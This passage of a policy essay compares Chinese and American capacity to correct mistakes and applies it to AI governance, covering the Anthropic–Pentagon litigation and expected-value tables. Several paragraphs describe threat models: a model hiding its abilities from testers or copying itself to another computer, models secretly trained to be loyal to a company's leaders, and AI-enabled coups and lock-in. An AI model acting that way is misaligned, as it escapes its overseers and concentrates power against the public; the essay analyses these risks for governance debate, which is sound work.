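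| Zero-COVID after Omicron | About 11 months | Lockdowns, then perhaps 1.87 million deaths on exit | Uncontrolled infections, economic damage and protests | Rarely; censors deleted most criticism |
| Technology crackdown | About 16 months | More than $1 trillion in share value | A weak economy and falling markets | Partly; investors could sell |

People can disagree about when some of these policies became mistakes. Much of the case for regulating Alibaba was sound, for instance, and only the severity of the campaign was clearly wrong. But the time the government took to change course varied widely, from 16 months to soften one policy to 35 years to abandon another.

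China's leaders corrected mistakes fastest when they received information that nobody below them could falsify. On 22 December 2023, regulators published draft limits on spending in video games, and the two largest Chinese games companies lost about $80 billion in market value that day. Officials would have found it much harder to falsify a Hong Kong share price than a harvest report in 1959. Within five weeks, the regulators had removed the draft from their website.

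### Why the spread of outcomes matters

Four cases from one country could mislead. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth consistently changes afterwards, the change of leader is probably the cause. They found that a leader who was one standard deviation better raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats, especially those without a legislature or parties to restrain them, and they could not detect an effect in democracies. In China, annual growth averaged 1.7% under Mao and 6.4% after his death.

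This fits the idea that autocracies keep bad policies for as long as the leader wants them, but it doesn't prove it, since growth also reflects luck and history. Easterly and Pennings warn in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what that leader contributed.

Dani Rodrik's *Institutions for High-Quality Growth* (2000) found that democracies had steadier and more predictable growth than autocracies and coped better with economic shocks, but it found no clear difference in average growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu and colleagues, however, estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years. Tim Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Making Autocracy Work* (2007) pointed out that autocracies are common among both the best and the worst performers. It argued that an autocracy does well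 when the elite who put the leader in power can remove him without losing their own positions, and it found that leaders changed more often in the successful autocracies it studied.

A wider spread matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose democracies and autocracies both average 3% growth, and growth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for democracies and 4 for autocracies. The chance of growth below −3% would then be about 0.13% for a democracy and 6.7% for an autocracy, about fifty times as high. Autocracies would also be about fifty times as likely to grow by more than 9%. Some people might accept that gamble for ordinary economic policy. It looks much worse for AI if a very bad result is permanent, because no later success could make up for it.

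But the studies of growth measure ordinary economies, and their results seem to depend more on constraints on leaders than on elections. American AI policy since 2025 has come mostly from one president and his appointees, without a new statute, so the range of possible outcomes has been wider than the country's reputation as a democracy suggests.

China has been moving in the same direction. It removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. Shih told Patel that members of the party's top committee used to debate policy as near-equals and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi has since moved most decisions into small groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree. Shih also said that senior officials who stall risk being purged. If Besley and Kudamatsu are right, these changes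 remove part of what made Chinese autocracy work so well after Mao.

### Local trials

The best case for Chinese adaptability comes from the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. In *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), he describes a cycle that starts when local officials try a new policy, with or without permission. The central government then picks the trials it likes, has other regions copy them, and turns the result into national law. Farmers in Anhui divided up collective land among households in the late 1970s, well before the party endorsed the practice nationally. Shenzhen and other special economic zones began trying out foreign investment in 1980. Testing policies locally lets the government discover mistakes while they are still small, which is close to what Popper recommended to democracies.

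In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined how much the government could learn from 633 policy experiments run since 1980. In more than 80% of them, officials had chosen places richer than average. Local politicians also put extra money and effort into making the experiments succeed, and other places could not match that once the policy spread. The central government did not fully allow for either problem, so it tended to expect too much from the policies it adopted.

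Leaders can also ignore a good experiment. In 1985 the government let couples in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than the country's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses. The trial suggested that the one-child limit was unnecessary, but the government kept it for another fifteen years.

Air pollution shows the system at its best. For years local officials had understated it, because their careers depended partly on the figures. The central government then installed monitors that reported automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that reported levels of one common pollutant rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitors were automatic. Average levels of fine particles fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, a faster improvement than most democracies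 have managed. The government did this while limiting public debate. In 2015 censors removed *Under the Dome*, a widely watched documentary about the smog, about a week after its release.

In AI policy, China's quickest adjustment came in 2023. In April the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data and models' answers were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Chinese lawyers, academics and companies criticised the draft openly during a month of public comment. In the final version, published in July, regulators asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, exempted models not offered to the public, and dropped the specific fines. They kept the demand that AI uphold "core socialist values". The regulators had corrected an obvious error in three months, but they had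 invited the criticism, and the error threatened nobody's power.

### Swings in Chinese regulation

China's rules are not reliably stable either. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in *High Wire* (2024) that concentrated power makes its regulation of technology swing between neglect and excessive severity. In her account, agencies have little reason to report trouble in an industry while top leaders favour it, so problems build up. When the leaders turn against the industry, the agencies compete to look tough, and the courts are too weak to restrain them. The damage then grows until the leaders order them to stop.

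This weakens the common complaint that American policy changes with the president, because critics cannot assume that Chinese policy is any more dependable for companies or foreign governments. American companies could at least sue over the June 2026 controls, and one of Anthropic's customers did. Ant had no realistic way to challenge the decision that stopped its listing.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang put AI in the lenient phase. She thought the existing rules mostly encouraged the industry and did little to protect the public, and that delaying stricter regulation could lead to accidents or even disasters. By late 2026 the government was signaling a change, though so far mainly in statements.

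### Chinese AI policy in 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that China still has no national AI law. The agency had made much the same promise on 31 July, according to TMTPost (2026), and the justice minister had said in March that work on AI legislation would accelerate this year. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed an AI law, but the 2025 plan left it out. China has been no quicker than Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law, although its ministries can bind companies without a statute.

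The commerce ministry went further in October by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need approval to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites or apps. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, so it might not stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. The draft may also change, as the 2023 rules did.

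A stronger warning followed on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) relays Sheehan's judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, but cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

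The essay was one of several such statements. In February a state newspaper had carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on why safety should be the top priority with superintelligence (published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, 2026). In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly creating a system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning in an official safety framework that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Straits Times, 2026) describes policymakers as preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic.

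Given these statements, an argument from the 2025 LessWrong discussion that Tomás B. began now looks out of date. Jackson Wagner thought China seemed to be racing ahead without much thought about where AI might lead, and asked where its prominent scientists were who warned of extinction. He acknowledged that the government might simply be more opaque. Another commenter pointed out that a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, had already described a debate about this in China. By late 2026 the debate had reached the party's own journal.

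However, it is easier to discuss a danger than to admit a mistake. Qing Yuan's examples include deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and flaws in open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. The essay names no Chinese company and no Chinese policy that failed. It criticises unnamed countries for repeated rounds of unilateral export controls, a month after China had proposed export controls of its own. It calls for warning systems, emergency plans and firm red lines, but not for slower development.

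Chinese developers do not seem to be slowing either. jacquesthibs reports the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting added little detail.

### Whether the party would brake sooner

In his interview, Shih makes the unusual argument that the party's selfishness might lead China to stop a dangerous AI before the United States would. Party leaders fear that a rival, abroad or even inside the party, could use powerful AI to take their power, so they want a way to shut everything down. As evidence he cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whose responsibilities include AI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were.

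Shih expected the party to put people in government agencies and companies with the job of stopping AI if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, already had someone who could do this, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. A Chinese official would probably need only a phone call, whereas American officials had to send Anthropic a letter and worked out the legal basis as they went.

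Patel objected that Chinese leaders had so far reacted to better AI with enthusiasm, and that Xi had met DeepSeek's founder and urged faster progress. Shih agreed that they want to develop AI. But a government can push for fast progress and still insist on ways to slow or stop it. China's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips shows that it will sometimes accept slower AI progress, though in that case it did so for self-reliance rather than safety.

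The argument is weakest on what would prompt an official to shut down an AI. Asked for an example, Shih suggested an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party banned in 1999, faster than censors could remove it. A model that was trying to escape human control would have no reason to do that. It might give acceptable answers to every political question while hiding its abilities from testers or copying itself to another computer. The staff Shih describes are trained to look for forbidden speech and may be poor at noticing deception by a machine. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, shutting the model down at headquarters would do little to stop copies from running elsewhere.

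Critics also reply that officials hide bad news. After local officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, the central government sensibly built a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. But in December 2019 Wuhan's health officials told doctors to clear such reports with them first, and the network failed to raise the alarm. The police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the new disease and later died of it.

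The habit extends beyond epidemics. Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2016) compared the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with the growth in their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The gap widened in years when a province changed its leaders and the figures mattered more for officials' careers.

Whether officials report bad news about AI to their superiors would depend on whom it embarrasses. An official who reports that a company's model has helped dissidents looks vigilant, but one who reports that a model escaped from a laboratory he supervised invites questions about why he let it happen. Shih's brake should therefore work best against threats from outside the party's favoured projects and worst against accidents inside them.

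American companies also hide bad news. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its loss-of-control incidents from the public. But an elected state official investigated, uncovered the incidents and published the number, against the wishes of a company central to the American lead. It's hard to think of anyone in China who could do the same to a company Xi had praised.

### Which errors each system catches

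China seems to correct a mistake quickly when its leaders can see the harm for themselves and can change course without losing face or power. The draft rules on games and generative AI met both conditions, and the war on pollution met them once the government had monitors it could trust. But the Great Leap Forward and zero-COVID were the top leader's own policies, and a large bureaucracy defended the one-child policy. In cases like these, an American president faces opponents who gain from exposing the mistake and can try to do so without going to prison, though they do not always succeed.

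America's weakness is acting on what everybody already knows. Months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had passed no law on containing dangerous models. If a Chinese company's agents had caused such a public disaster, Beijing could have imposed a rule on all the company's competitors within days. Zhang's account of earlier crackdowns suggests it might well have overreacted, but with a dangerous technology, overreacting often does less harm than underreacting.

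The first sign that an AI is starting to escape human control is more likely to be a strange test result, known to a few engineers and embarrassing to their employer, than anything the public can see. American engineers can resign and speak to reporters, as some have, while a Chinese engineer would have to persuade superiors who may prefer not to know. This gives the United States an advantage, though a smaller one since 2026, when its government began keeping more of its own test results secret.

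## Whether American checks would survive an American AI lead

American engineers can resign and speak to reporters because courts protect them and newspapers are free to print what they say. The argument for an American lead assumes that these protections will last once the United States has that lead. Some researchers doubt they will, because a large lead in AI would also give some Americans a great deal of new power over others.

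### The people a ruler needs

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the building, and within three hours 190 of them had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

Every government so far has depended on people's cooperation. Soldiers have to be willing to fire, officials have to carry out instructions, and workers have to produce the wealth the government taxes. They seldom refuse, but a leader has to consider that they might. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint, and describe three ways to seize power with it. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey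 only him. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI so good at hacking, strategy and weapons design that nobody else could resist.

The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and no country could quickly build enough robots or drones to replace a force of that size. But a coup needs only enough force to hold a capital city, and office staff are easier to replace than soldiers. If an AI reads the intercepted messages and picks the people to arrest, no clerk has a chance to see the list and leak it.

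The effect on workers is more speculative. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of wages would lose little in a general strike. Political scientists have studied a similar situation in countries that depend on oil revenue. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing oil revenue did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Americans would also have the vote before the AI money arrived, and could use their votes to decide who gets it.

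### Whether the machines would obey

AI might be better than soldiers at refusing an illegal order. A general planning a coup needs only some willing troops, whereas an army of identical models trained to refuse would all refuse. But anyone who could retrain the model could quickly change the whole army's loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to set rules against helping with a coup, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. They want similar rules for a government's own use of AI, where a president would have the most reason to resist them.

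In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a superintelligent AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, but they doubt that a country racing China would have time to work out those principles. They also argue that if superintelligence gave one state the overwhelming military advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely to succeed. The secrecy of a race would also keep the public and most of Congress from objecting in time.

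The conclusion depends on the assumption about overwhelming power, which Katzke and Futerman borrow from the people they criticise. If AI improves gradually and several developers stay close in capability, no small group gets such an advantage. A weapon that is decisive against other countries may also be of little use at home. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but President Harry Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in 1946, and the Supreme Court struck down his seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952.

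Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can read people's messages and help the police find them. The Manhattan Project also shows how secrecy can weaken congressional oversight. As a senator, Truman led the committee that investigated waste in war production, but he stopped asking about the project when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned what it was building only after he became president.

### Whether a seizure of power would last

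*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove causes that have ended past dictatorships, such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and social or technological change that favours new values. Software can store a set of goals exactly, AI officials do not age, and copies can check one another for changes in their goals. An institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power could overthrow it. This would be *lock-in*, a state of affairs that its beneficiaries can maintain indefinitely.

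They claim that such stability is feasible, not that it will happen. It would require AI that reliably keeps its goals, which nobody can yet guarantee, and a ruler or coalition with no serious rival. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors later defended the idea much more fully.

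The same technology could lock in good institutions, for example by enforcing a rule that elections take place on time. The self-correction argument can fail even if lock-in does not last millions of years. If an American president escaped all checks for thirty years while AI transformed the world, voters could not correct the decisions that mattered most.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of these questions have already reached the courts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also two of the main ways AI could make a government less dependent on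 its people. Anthropic's own reasons were that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to go to two different courts to challenge the designations.

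| | Title 10, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | 26 March: blocks the designation | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it objected to a contract term |

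Judge Rita Lin found little evidence behind the designation. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes a four-page memorandum as the government's entire rationale. Officials had dropped their claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military was running it, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They still said they could not trust the company, citing its criticism of them in the press. Lin ruled that they had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. She never required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and her March order (Lin, 2026) left officials free to switch to another supplier by lawful means.

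The Washington judges were applying a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could limit what the military can do without any hidden switch. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

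The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, while nobody elected Anthropic's directors to decide how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a related point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that courts may review national security decisions, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a poor one for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

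On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

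The dispute is mixed evidence of how well American checks work. A court blocked one designation within 27 days of Trump's order, but the other has remained in force for nine months, and Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might have given in. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If he was right, one company's refusal limits the government only until a competitor signs the contract.

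### Officials whom the president can dismiss

Congress could write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into law and have an independent agency enforce them, but a president might dismiss the agency's leaders. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. By law, a president can dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered her case. It had issued similar orders earlier that year about labour and consumer safety regulators.

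Orders that let the president remove a regulator while her case is pending give regulators a reason to avoid annoying him, even if they would eventually win in court. An AI agency would need protections that work faster than a lawsuit. For example, Congress could require it to send its test results to the White House and both parties' committee leaders at the same time.

### How experts rate American democracy

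In its March 2026 report, which covers 2025, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg downgraded the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy", its category for states that hold free elections but put weaker limits on the executive. V-Dem asks specialists on each country, usually at least five for each question, to score matters such as judicial independence and press freedom. It uses a statistical model to adjust for unusually strict or lenient raters, then combines the scores into indices.

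Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues at US universities to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term.

Both measures depend on judgement. American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats and may be too gloomy about a Republican president. In 2024, Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much, and found little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that expert ratings had shown. They suggested that raters might have been influenced by the pessimism around them. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern leaders often weaken courts and the press while still holding elections, and that counting election results would miss this.

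The president's party lost both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which was objective evidence that American elections could still take power away from a ruling party. The result was much weaker evidence about whether courts and agencies could restrain the president between elections, which is where the experts had seen most of the damage.

### The checks that held

Courts have also ruled against Trump on matters he cares about far more than Anthropic. In December 2025 the Supreme Court, which includes three of his appointees, refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. A week later he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. This is strong evidence for the self-correction argument, because people who worry about coups fear the use of troops at home most.

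In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and he announced new ones under another statute the same day. Hegseth's use of two laws against Anthropic had a similar effect. Presidents have many old statutes to choose from, and a court can usually rule on only one at a time.

The states are harder for a president to get around. They run elections, including those for Congress and the presidency, and they have their own police, prosecutors and courts. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California can investigate and sue them even if the federal government objects. A conspirator would have to defeat or win over dozens of state governments, many of them controlled by the other party.

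But each of these checks depends on people to carry it out. The Supreme Court has no army, and its decision on the National Guard took effect because Trump and his officers complied. A governor relies on police who will follow state law when federal officials tell them not to. These examples come from a period when the president still needed many people to cooperate. They are good evidence that American checks can survive a hostile president with today's AI, but weaker evidence that they would survive one with AI that can do the work of those people.

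### What this does to the comparison with China

Americans' ability to correct their government's mistakes is a reason to prefer an American AI lead only if that ability survives the lead. China's political system never provided this reason to prefer a Chinese lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) also points out that a state that won the AI race might not remain stable at home.

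China also has restraints to lose, though weaker ones. Xi Jinping needs the army and millions of officials to cooperate, and he will die one day. China's great change of direction came after Mao's death. If Finnveden and his co-authors are right, AI could free a Chinese leader from depending on subordinates and let his policies outlive him unchanged. A Chinese AI lead could therefore also weaken the restraints that China's leaders face now.

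Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world led by a country with working checks is worth 100, and a world led by an unchecked ruler, American or Chinese, is worth 20. If American checks have a 90% chance of surviving, an American lead is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. At 50% it is worth 60, and at 10% it is worth 28. A Chinese lead is worth 20 in every case. So doubts about American checks shrink the American advantage but do not reverse it, unless an unchecked American ruler would be worse than a Chinese one.

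The risk has a larger effect on how the United States should pursue its lead. Suppose a fast, secret national project has an 80% chance of beating China but only a 40% chance of leaving American checks intact, while a slower, more open effort has a 60% chance of beating China and an 80% chance of preserving the checks.

| Approach | Chance of an American lead | Chance that checks survive the lead | Chance of a lead with working checks | Expected value |
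|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and secret | 80% | 40% | 32% | 45.6 |
| Slower and open | 60% | 80% | 48% | 58.4 |

On these numbers the slower approach is better, even though China wins twice as often. Someone who thought openness would shrink the American lead much more than assumed here, or that secrecy threatened the checks much less, would choose differently. But anyone who wants an American lead because Americans can correct their mistakes can't choose on the chance of winning alone.

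The numbers also don't cover most of the world's population. People in Indonesia or Brazil cannot vote out an American president who harms them, and American courts protect foreigners abroad much less than they protect citizens. Foreigners benefit from American self-correction mainly when Americans care what their government does overseas.
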